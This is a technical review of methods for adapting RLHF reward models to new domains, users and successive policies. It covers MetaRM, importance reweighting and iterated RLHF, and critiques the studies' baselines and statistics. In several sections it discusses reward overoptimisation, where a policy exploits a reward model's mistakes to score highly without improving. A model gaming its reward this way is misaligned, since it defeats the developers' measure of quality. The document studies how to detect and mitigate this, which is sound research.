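Both PPO baselines used a reward model trained on the pooled preference pairs of all the training subjects, so the experiment compares meta-learning with pooling. It doesn't isolate the effect of meta-learning, though, because the bilevel method also replaces PPO with weighted imitation of existing answers, which may suit this task better. A better baseline would use the pooled reward model's scores as the weights in the inner loss. Text from the test subjects also makes a difference, since giving it to PPO with the same reward model raised the average win rate by 3.5 points.

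GPT-4's judgments of these answers are also questionable. In an example from the paper, someone asks how far from the sun a floating human would feel an Earth-like temperature. The preferred Reddit answer cites 45°F (7°C) for a thermometer in space at the Earth's distance. The policy answered that no such distance exists because the heat would be overwhelming, and GPT-4 called this "more correct and useful".

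### The convergence theorem and the cost

Jia proves that after K outer steps, the average squared gradient of the outer loss is at most

O(1/K + 1/β²) + τ.

The term τ comes from the noise in gradients computed on single examples. More outer steps don't reduce it, though larger batches should.

The proof assumes that the policy's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. A neural network's loss isn't strongly convex, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections gives different parameters but exactly the same policy. The conditions on the learning rate also imply that every inner step closes at least 42% of the remaining distance to the best policy, which is hard to believe when a step uses one text and a learning rate of at most 0.00005. Even if these assumptions held, a small gradient would mean only that training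 had settled, not that the reward model suits a domain it wasn't trained on.

Jia chose D, the number of inner steps per outer step, from 50, 100, 150 and 200. Each inner step needs a forward and a backward pass of the policy and a score from the reward model, and the outer gradient then has to pass back through that step. If the two networks are the same size, I estimate that each inner step takes about as much compute as two ordinary reward-model updates on a preference pair, so one outer step takes as much as 100 to 400 updates. On the Reddit data, the outer loss levelled off after about 3,000 outer steps. With one pair per outer step, as in the printed algorithm, those steps take as much compute as 300,000 to 1.2 million ordinary updates, compared with about 15,000 updates for a single pass over the pooled pairs.

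### Adapting the reward model with a few labels

If people can label even a few pairs from the new domain, the reward model itself can adapt. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used MAML to do this for simulated robot arms. They pretrained on 10 kinds of task, such as opening a window, each in 25 variations. For each variation, they used the known reward to automatically label 6,000 comparisons of short movement clips.

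They then tested the method on six unseen tasks, collecting new comparisons while the robot's policy trained. Each time labels arrived, they reset the reward model to its meta-learned starting point and adapted it again to all the labels collected so far for the new task. Success rates came close to 100% on almost all the tasks, with a twentieth of the comparisons used in earlier work on PEBBLE, a method that learns each task from scratch. With that few comparisons, PEBBLE learned no useful policy. Adapting from the latest parameters instead of resetting also did worse.

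The twentyfold saving shows that data from earlier tasks is valuable, but not that MAML is the best way to use it. None of the baselines, including PEBBLE, pretrained one reward model on the pooled tasks and then fine-tuned it on the new labels. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better when the new task is very different from the earlier ones. They saw a hint of this when a person supplied the labels for closing a door, and pretraining seemed to hinder the reward model.

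### Adapting to a new user

Most such work on language models treats each person as a task, because people disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. A reward model trained on both users' choices together gives the two responses nearly equal scores and satisfies neither user. If 70% of users prefer the formal response, this pooled model can predict at most 70% of their choices, however much data it has. Jia's reward model has the same limit, because all domains share it and it stays fixed at test time.

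Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, give each user a weighted sum of shared base rewards:

r_user(x, y) = w_1 · φ_1(x, y) + w_2 · φ_2(x, y).

MAML trains the starting weights and the base rewards together, and a new user's labels change only the weights. Suppose the base rewards measure accuracy and formality, and their starting weights are 1 and 0. A new user picks the casual response from two equally accurate ones. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 moves the weights to 1 and −0.5, so the reward model still prefers a correct formal answer to a wrong casual one, by 0.5. If the weights had started at 0 and 0, the same step would have moved them to 0 and −0.5, and the reward model would prefer the wrong answer.

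The tests used PRISM, a set of conversations rated by 1,287 people, and Reddit summaries rated by 40 people. Half the users were left out of training and supplied a few labels at test time. The table shows accuracy on those users' other pairs, averaged over 20 random splits. LoRe is an earlier method that also combines shared base rewards, but without meta-learning.

| Data | Pooled | LoRe | Meta-learned | Meta-learned, newer features |
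|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 64.2 | 63.1 | 64.9 | 65.2 |
| Summaries, 100 pairs per training user | 67.8 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 69.6 |
| Summaries, 150 pairs per training user | 68.2 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 69.8 |

The last column uses representations from a newer public reward model, while the pooled model apparently used the older one. With the older representations, meta-learning beat pooling by 0.7 points on PRISM and by 1.2 and 1.3 on the summaries. These gains are small, and Cai and colleagues mark only the results with the newer representations as statistically significant.

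In the PRISM ablations, removing meta-learning lowered accuracy on unseen users from 64.9% to 63.1%, but this drop overstates what meta-learning adds over pooling. The version without it fits each user's weights independently and does worse than the pooled model, so most of the 1.8 points only makes up for a loss that pooling avoids. Replacing the two base rewards with a single network, still trained by meta-learning, gave 63.8%, also below the pooled model. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from letting a handful of labels change very few weights.

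Cai and colleagues also put extra weight on users whom the adapted model fits badly. On PRISM, the tenth of users with the lowest accuracy averaged 37.9%. That is below chance, but sampling noise could explain it. If every user had a true accuracy of 65% and ten test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports a much larger advantage over a pooled model. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, its method's AUROC was 10–15% higher on both PRISM and a second dataset. The method also needed 25 times less data than training a separate model for each user. It is hard to explain why these results differ from Cai's on PRISM, but the two teams used different measures and may have built their test pairs differently. Like LoRe, this method shares reward factors between users, so its success is evidence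 for a shared structure more than for trial steps. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) also learns features shared between users, then fits each new user by logistic regression on a few dozen ranked pairs. This problem is convex, so it doesn't need a meta-learned starting point.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains a model to infer a person's reward from a few example preferences in its input, so adapting to that person takes no gradient steps. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) instead trains a small set of extra weights on each user's past choices at test time.

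### New domains and the missing baseline

A new language is closer to a new domain than a new user is. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) treats each language as a task, learns a starting reward model across languages, and adapts it to a new language with a few gradient steps on preference pairs from that language. The adapted reward model then trains a policy for the new language. A developer could also treat each subject or successive policy as a task. The natural baseline is a pooled reward model fine-tuned on the same new pairs, which takes far less compute to train and already starts from what the old domains have in common.

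Meta-learning helps most when preferences conflict across the old domains, because the average of conflicting preferences can be a poor starting point. It adds little when the domains agree, because pooling their data already estimates the preference they share.

Fine-tuning on a few labels can also damage what the reward model had already learned. *FLoRA* (2025) gives a simulated robotics example in which a reward model had learned to reward closing a drawer. The researchers fine-tuned it on 200 comparisons that favoured approaching from the right. The new policy learned to avoid the left side, but its performance on the whole task dropped drastically. When new labels all concern one difference, they don't cover the rest of the task, so they don't stop the reward model from forgetting it.

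*When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) proposes an evaluation that would detect this. It tests adaptation to new users with 30, 100 and 300 preference pairs per user, and uses *RewardBench* to check whether the adapted model has lost accuracy elsewhere. The same design would work for a new domain, with the fine-tuned pooled model as a baseline at each number of pairs.

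## Updating the reward model between rounds of RLHF

In iterative RLHF, the developer has to adapt the reward model to a new policy in every round. Most proposed methods try to avoid the cost of new labels. These methods are hard to evaluate because a new round usually changes several things besides the reward model.

### One round, in order

1. Sample several responses from the current policy to each of a set of prompts like those users now send.
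2. Have people compare a few hundred pairs of these responses, and measure the share that the current reward model ranks correctly.
3. Update the reward model, then test it on new pairs kept out of its training and on some old pairs.
4. Train the policy against the updated reward model.
5. Have people compare the new policy's responses with the previous policy's.
6. Decide whether to run another round, and which policy to keep.

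A developer can use new labels for both testing and training by testing first. With 1,000 new pairs, all 1,000 give a fair test of the old reward model, with a standard error of 1.4 points if its accuracy is near 70%. The developer can then train on 700 pairs and test the updated model on the other 300, with a standard error of 2.6 points.

An update can also change the scale of the reward model's scores, which changes the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on RLHF, dealt with this by normalising the scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the original language model. Repeating this normalisation on the same responses after each update makes rounds easier to compare.

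Even after a successful update, the reward model lags behind the policy, because the developer fits it to the current policy's responses and step 4 then moves the policy away from them. Step 2 of the next round measures how much accuracy the reward model lost as a result, so that check is worth doing even when the developer expects to stop.

### Retraining on the original labels with MetaRM

Dou and colleagues tested MetaRM over several rounds. In each round, they retrained the reward model on the original preference pairs and unlabelled responses from the latest policy, then ran PPO. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the judge preferred the new policy's response to the SFT model's.

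| Round | Harmlessness, GPT-4 | Harmlessness, people | Helpfulness, GPT-4 | Helpfulness, people | Summaries, GPT-4 | Summaries, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 48 | 39 | 44 | 51 | 54 |
| 2 | 65 | 63 | 62 | 65 | 55 | 57 |
| 3 | 69 | 72 | 73 | 69 | 67 | 63 |
| 4 | 64 | 68 | 67 | 65 | 78 | 77 |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | 72 | 69 |

The early improvement is far too large to be explained by chance. GPT-4's win rates rose by 25 to 34 points between the first round and the best one. Each test used 100 prompts, so the difference between two rounds has a standard error of 6 to 7 points if the samples are independent.

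The final decline is less certain. GPT-4's win rates fell by 5 or 6 points in the last round of each task, which is within one standard error. Averaged over the three tasks, the fall is 5.7 points with a standard error of 3.7. Some fall is also likely after any peak, because the highest win rate was probably due partly to luck. Dou and colleagues interpret the decline as an upper limit to their method, but the data fit a plateau about as well.

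They then compared the best round for each task with other methods. Each cell gives the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest are ties.

| Task (best round) | PPO, GPT-4 | PPO, people | DPO, GPT-4 | DPO, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (3) | 54–15 | 58–18 | 49–35 | 53–33 |
| Helpfulness (3) | 65–5 | 67–5 | 58–7 | 56–10 |
| Summaries (4) | 62–31 | 54–27 | 59–35 | 66–20 |

Choosing MetaRM's best round using the same evaluation that is reported slightly inflates its results. If three rounds were equally good, with a true win rate of 67%, the best of them would look about 4 points better than it was. This bias is too small to explain MetaRM's leads of 31 to 60 points over ordinary PPO in GPT-4's judgements. Its 14-point lead over DPO on harmlessness is less certain because it has a standard error of 9 points.

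A bigger problem is that the preprint reports no ordinary PPO run as long as MetaRM's three rounds of PPO. In the first round, MetaRM's reward curve was almost the same as that of ordinary PPO, as Dou and colleagues expected, because the policy had not yet moved away from the preference data. The difference between round three and ordinary PPO therefore arose in the later rounds, which added more policy training as well as more MetaRM. Wang and colleagues also mention a "dynamic KL penalty term" in the caption to their report's training curves. If the penalty changed between rounds, that alone could have improved the policy.

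A fair control would run the same number of rounds with the same penalties but without the trial step.

The GPT-4 judge's instructions for summaries mention "potential harm", as the dialogue instructions do, which is odd because a summary should mainly be judged on accuracy and completeness. The human judges had broader instructions, to consider quality, usefulness and harmlessness, and their win rates in the two tables are within 8 points of GPT-4's. So the wording probably did not create the main result, though it makes GPT-4's figures for summaries harder to interpret.

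In the fourth round of RLHF on dialogue, the reward kept rising while perplexity, a measure of how improbable the policy's text is to a language model, began to fluctuate. Dou and colleagues conclude that the reward may no longer be reliable by then and that only GPT-4 or people can determine when to stop. This weakens the method's main advantage, saving the labels for training the reward model, because the developer still has to pay for judgements in every round.

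Wang and colleagues list "less rigorous evaluation" and a lack of new preference data among their report's limitations. They also tested their contrastive reward models in PPO, but they don't describe a second round of RLHF with them, so those experiments don't show whether a contrastive loss helps once the policy has changed.

### Learning from the policy's samples without labels

A related method does use an unlabelled loss on a trained policy's responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) trained a policy with PPO, sampled ten responses to each prompt, retrained the reward model with these samples, and trained a second policy from the SFT model. Restarting from the SFT model is good design because it prevents the second policy from benefiting from the first one's training.

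They tried two ways of using the samples. The first treats two responses to one prompt as two views of the same thing and adds this loss to the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −I(z_1; z_2) + D(z_1, z_2).

I is the mutual information between the two responses' representations, and D is a symmetrized KL divergence between them. The D term pulls the two representations together, and the I term keeps the network from doing this trivially by representing every prompt the same way.

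This is close to a contrastive loss, but it pulls two responses to the same prompt together, while SimCSE pushes them apart. Lang and colleagues argue that the two responses share the information relevant to the task and differ only superficially. That assumption is risky for ranking. If one response gives the right dose of a medicine and the other gives ten times as much, the reward model needs to keep that difference.

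The second way creates new preference pairs. A language model groups the ten responses by meaning, and the largest group's share of the responses is used as the confidence. Suppose seven responses name Canberra as Australia's capital, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The confidence is then 0.7. If that passes a threshold, the method takes the Canberra response with the highest reward as chosen and one of the other three as rejected. If seven responses had named Sydney, the method would create a wrong label with the same confidence. It is also unclear what agreement means for poems or advice, where good responses differ.

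Policies were compared with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 AlpacaFarm instructions. In GPT-style simulated judgements, PPO won 46.8% of comparisons, the two-view method 49.1% and the synthetic pairs 50.2%. With human labels and human judges, the win rates were 55.1%, 56.5% and 57.4%. Each has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so no single difference is convincing, but both alternatives to PPO also beat it on two smaller test sets. Small differences are harder to trust because the PPO figures came from the original AlpacaFarm study.

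### Reweighting the old pairs

The original preference data may already contain some responses like the new policy's. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give such pairs more weight when they retrain the reward model. The weight of a pair is

w = [π_new(y_c | x) · π_new(y_r | x)] / [π_SFT(y_c | x) · π_SFT(y_r | x)].

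This is importance weighting, a standard correction for data from the wrong distribution. Averaged over enough pairs, the weighted loss equals the loss on pairs from the new policy, as long as people would judge the new pairs by the same preferences. The developer can reuse the old responses and labels but needs the probability of each response under both the old and new policies, so the method can't use preference data from unknown sources.

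The correction matters because a real network can't represent people's preferences exactly, so it fits some responses better than others. Weighting the pairs makes the fit closer on the kind of responses the new policy produces. If the network could represent the preferences exactly, the same parameters would be best for any mix of pairs, and with unlimited data the weighting would make no difference.

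The drawback is that a few pairs can dominate. For example, a style might make up 10% of the SFT model's responses but 90% of the new policy's.

| Responses in the new style | Share of old pairs | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1% | 81 | 81% |
| One | 18% | 1 | 18% |
| Neither | 81% | 1/81 | 1% |

With 10,000 old pairs, the 100 in the first row carry 81% of the weight. The usual formula for the effective number of pairs, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 150. The coverage coefficient from the bound by Tang and colleagues measures the same reduction. The coefficient is 2.85 here, and the effective number is the actual number divided by the coefficient's fourth power.

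The method's theory has the same weakness. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the reweighted estimate approaches the best reward model for the new policy as the number of pairs grows, but their error bound is proportional to the largest weight. If that weight rises from 1 to 81, the developer needs about 6,600 times as many pairs for the same guarantee.

To control this, they shrink the weights. In the language-model experiments, they raise each weight to the power η = 0.001, and a second adjustment keeps weights from exceeding 10. A weight of 81 becomes about 1.004. Real weights are more extreme because they multiply the probabilities of hundreds of tokens. If the log ratio of each response in a pair is 12, the raw weight is about 26 billion, but raising it to the power η alone reduces it to about 1.02. The reweighted loss is therefore probably very close to the ordinary one.

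The policies nonetheless improved. A public 8-billion-parameter reward model was the gold model. It labelled about 278,000 pairs and was also used to evaluate the policies. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which it scored the policy's response higher than a reference response.

| Task and policy | PPO | DPO | Synthetic pairs | Reweighted, two stages | Reweighted, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
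| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 43.7 | 57.1 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 76.1 | 72.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 64.8 | – | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 70.3 | – | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 12.4 | 23.6 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 67.6 | 60.8 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The 6.9-billion-parameter policy was trained with GRPO instead of PPO. The first stage uses the ordinary reward model, so the three-stage method updates the reward model twice. On summaries, ordinary PPO and the three-stage method both trained on 300,000 samples, so the comparison controls for training length, which the MetaRM experiments do not. The team's own version of the synthetic-pair method from Lang and colleagues did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four tests.

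The gains may come from changes other than reweighting. After each stage, Ackermann and colleagues also switch the KL penalty's reference from the SFT model to the latest policy, and reset the value model and the optimiser. They tested these changes separately on summaries with the 1-billion-parameter policy.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6 |
| PPO with resets | 60.0 |
| PPO with a moving KL reference | 67.5 |
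| Full method, two stages | 68.6 |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7 |

The moving reference alone accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained over three stages. The remaining 4.2 points could be partly noise, because each version was run only once, and this policy's win rates had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points across three runs in the main experiment.

Another of their tests also suggests that the weights matter little. With η between 0.001 and 0.03, the two-stage win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend, against 64.4% for PPO. At η = 0.03, the pair with a raw weight of 26 billion would have a weight of about 2, so the reweighting is no longer negligible, yet the win rate was 72.2%. If the correction caused the improvement, strengthening it should probably have changed the win rate more. A run with η = 0 and the same retraining and moving reference would isolate the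 correction's effect.

Retraining the reward model may help even without the weights, because a second model trained on the same pairs in a different order makes somewhat different mistakes. The policy then loses some of the reward it gained by exploiting the first model's mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured this effect separately from the others.

The best evidence that reweighting can work comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where the weights were not shrunk and the reward network had only four hidden units. The reweighted reward model ranked the current policy's samples more accurately than the original one, and the policy nearly reached the optimum in three stages while ordinary PPO stagnated. The raw weights are far harder to use with long text responses.

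*WPO* (2024) modifies DPO with a simpler weighting: it gives old pairs more weight when their responses are more probable under the current policy, adjusted for length, but doesn't divide by their probability under the model that wrote them. Ackermann and colleagues note that this corrects the shift only if the original model was equally likely to write every response. In their tests, WPO beat DPO by 1.0 to 3.3 points on summaries with three of the four policies, but lost to it on both chat tests.

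### Collecting new labels

Reweighting the old data can't help if they contain no pairs like the new ones. The old data in the two-feature example had none, and the reward model, with weights of 0.2 on quality and 0.8 on length, scored the better new response 0.2 lower than the worse one. The next table shows the effect of one training update, with a learning rate of 1, when the developer labels pairs like the new one and adds them to the training data.

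| Share of new pairs in training | Gap on the new pair after one update |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.07 |
| 10% | −0.01 |
| 50% | +0.21 |

The share matters because old pairs keep pulling the weight on length upwards. With a 10% share, further updates would also correct the ranking, but more slowly.

Collecting labels as the policy changes is an old idea. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* already described gathering new samples during training and periodically retraining the reward model. Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, which produced HH-RLHF, repeated the whole cycle to fix poor calibration among high-scoring responses, because the first dataset had too few of them. Meta followed the same principle with its batches for Llama 2 and its later updates for chat characters. For Llama 3, according to Ackermann and colleagues, Meta went through several stages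 of selecting the best samples, supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what to do with the labels once they arrive. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. Each of four rounds added preferences on 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions, with responses from the latest policy. The developer could train the next reward model on

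- the newest 1,000 pairs only,
- a sample of 1,000 pairs from all rounds, or
- every pair collected so far.

Training on every pair gave the highest gold scores, most clearly when the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model was between 50 and 200. Sampling was slightly better than using only the newest pairs. Including every prompt exactly once in the sample hardly helped.

All three choices beat the first round. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, the gold score of the first-round policy fell below zero, while the fourth-round policies stayed above it. The version with only the newest 1,000 pairs improved even though its reward model had no more data in round four than in round one, which shows that it matters which policy wrote the responses, as well as how many pairs there are.

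The advantage of keeping all the pairs is harder to explain, since in round four that reward model was trained on 4,000 pairs and the others on 1,000. The small difference between sampling and using only the newest pairs suggests that quantity matters more than variety. Training a reward model on 4,000 pairs from the SFT model in a single round would show how much a developer gains by spreading the same number of labels over four rounds. Keeping all the pairs also takes more computation, because with one pass per round the developer processes 10,000 pairs over four rounds instead of 4,000, though this is usually a small amount compared with PPO.

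The gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in the fourth whatever the team tried. Wolf and colleagues also compared each reward model's full distribution of scores with the gold model's. The two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round, which the average scores partly hid. A developer should therefore have people label some high-scoring responses, because errors on those responses affect the policy most.

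Programs can replace some human labellers for responses that can be checked automatically. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a loop for image captioning and image generation in which automatic verifiers label the policy's own candidates. It reports that only this supervision changed results in deployment, while benchmark accuracy levelled off under every change to training. The result supports labelling responses from the current policy, though such verifiers are less useful for judging tone or tact.

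### Combining reward models from different rounds

After four rounds, a developer has four reward models and can average their scores, take the lowest score, or average their weights into a single network. A policy may have learned to produce a response that exploits a mistake in the first reward model.

| Response | Scores from four reward models | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits a mistake | 6, 1, 1, 1 | 2.25 | 1 |
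| Good | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 2 |

Taking the mean scores the exploit higher, while taking the minimum scores the good response higher. However, if even one reward model wrongly gives a good response a low score, the minimum will be low too. Both methods require putting the scores on a common scale and running all four networks during PPO.

Averaging the weights produces one network, so it takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model. If only the linear scoring layer differed between rounds, averaging the weights would give exactly the same scores as averaging the outputs. The scores can differ when the whole network has changed.

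*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied ensembles in a single round, with a gold model. Wolf and colleagues note that simple averaging brought only limited gains in that study, and that weight averaging beat ensembles in WARM (2024), which introduced it for reward models.

In their own four-round test with the smaller reward models, averaging the scores or the weights was about as good as using the latest reward model alone, and worse than training one model on all the pairs. Their reward models came from different rounds, while most earlier ensembles used models trained on the same data. Reward models from different rounds should share fewer mistakes, but the older ones weren't trained on responses like the newest policy's. Including them in the average brings back some of the inaccuracy on those responses that the new labels were meant to fix.

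With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, both the mean and the minimum improved considerably, and by the fourth round they nearly matched the results of training on all the pairs. These models are still tiny, so it is hard to say what would happen at 7 billion parameters. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles can't correct mistakes that all members share, so a developer who already has the labels would do best to train one model on all of them first, and then check whether an ensemble adds anything.

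### Where the next policy starts

The developer can start each round from the SFT model or from the latest policy. Wolf and colleagues found that starting from the SFT model was the most robust. When they continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Its responses had also become less varied, which left PPO with fewer alternatives to learn from.

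They also tried a compromise that starts the policy from weights interpolated between its previous starting and final weights. Results improved steadily from round to round, especially with larger reward models, but didn't match those from restarting, and runs that had already overoptimised badly didn't recover.

Ackermann and colleagues got good results from continuing to train the previous round's policy and moving the KL reference along with it. The most likely reason their results differ from those of Wolf's team is the state of the policy at the end of each round, since continuing keeps any bad behavior it has learned as well as the useful training. Ackermann's team trained their first reward model on about 278,000 pairs and used a KL penalty of 0.05. Wolf's team had 1,000 pairs in the first round and a penalty of 0.0001, so the first policy could go badly wrong before anyone updated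 the reward model.

Moving the KL reference to the new policy is justified only if the updated reward model is accurate near that policy. Otherwise, the developer loses the protection that the SFT model provided without any benefit. The developer should first test the updated reward model on labelled responses from the new policy. If its accuracy on them has not recovered, keeping the SFT model as the reference is safer.

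Updating the reward model more often can give worse results. Ackermann and colleagues compared intervals of 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 samples between updates, and the longest worked best. They suspect that resetting the value model at each update leaves it inaccurate for a while, so frequent updates waste training. A developer who doesn't reset the value model might find that a different interval works best.

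### When to stop

MetaRM's win rates peaked in the third or fourth round, and Wolf and colleagues saw little improvement after the third. These results probably agree by coincidence, because the experiments differ in model size, labels and method, so they aren't a reason to stop every project after three rounds.

For this decision, comparing the new policy with the previous one is more useful than comparing it with the SFT model. By round three, MetaRM's harmlessness policy lost to the SFT model on only 3 of 100 prompts in GPT-4's judgement, so a comparison with the SFT model could show little further improvement.

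Suppose people compare the new policy with the previous one on 400 prompts, without ties, and the developer counts the round as a success if the new policy wins at least 52.5% of the comparisons. The standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a policy with a true win rate of 55% passes about 84% of the time, and a policy no better than the previous one passes about 16% of the time. If the true win rate is 55% in each of three rounds, the chance that at least one round fails is about 40%. Stopping after two failures in a row is therefore safer than stopping after one, provided that the developer keeps every policy and returns to the best.

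Small losses can add up unnoticed if the developer compares each policy only with its predecessor, so every second or third round should also include a comparison with the best earlier policy. The developer should also use one set of prompts to choose the final round and another to measure the win rate it reports. This removes the selection effect seen in the MetaRM results but requires a few hundred more comparisons.

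The learned reward should have no vote in the decision, because it also rises during overoptimisation.

### What to log each round

The MetaRM, synthetic-pair, reweighting and four-round studies all used policies of at most 7 billion parameters, and none describes production use. A developer who adopts one of these methods therefore has to find out from their own records whether it works.

| What to log | Warning sign | What it suggests | What to do |
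|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy on the current policy's responses | Falls while accuracy on old pairs holds | Policy shift, or responses closer in quality | Check labeller agreement, then add the new pairs to training |
| Ranking accuracy on old pairs | Falls after an update | The reward model has forgotten something, or people's standards have changed | Relabel a sample of old pairs, and retrain on all pairs if the labels still hold |
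| Agreement between labellers on new pairs | Falls | The responses are closer in quality | Label more pairs, and consider stopping |
| Separation on new responses | Shrinks | Either weaker discrimination or more similar responses | Check accuracy, and don't stretch the scores |
| Mean and spread of scores on a fixed set of SFT responses | Change after an update | The effective KL penalty has changed | Normalise the scores again |
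| Effective number of pairs, if reweighting | A small fraction of the total | A few pairs dominate training | Collect new labels |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | Rises much faster than in earlier rounds | The policy is leaving the labelled responses behind | End the round early and label new responses |
| Length, perplexity and repeated phrases | Jump during PPO | The policy may be exploiting a surface feature | Label pairs that differ in that feature |
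| Scores from earlier rounds' reward models | Disagree about the highest-scoring responses | At least one reward model is wrong about them | Send those responses to labellers first |
| Learned reward and human win rate | Reward rises while the win rate doesn't | Overoptimisation | Return to an earlier checkpoint and update the reward model |
| Win rate against the previous policy | Below the threshold in two successive rounds | A plateau or a decline | Stop, and keep the best policy so far |
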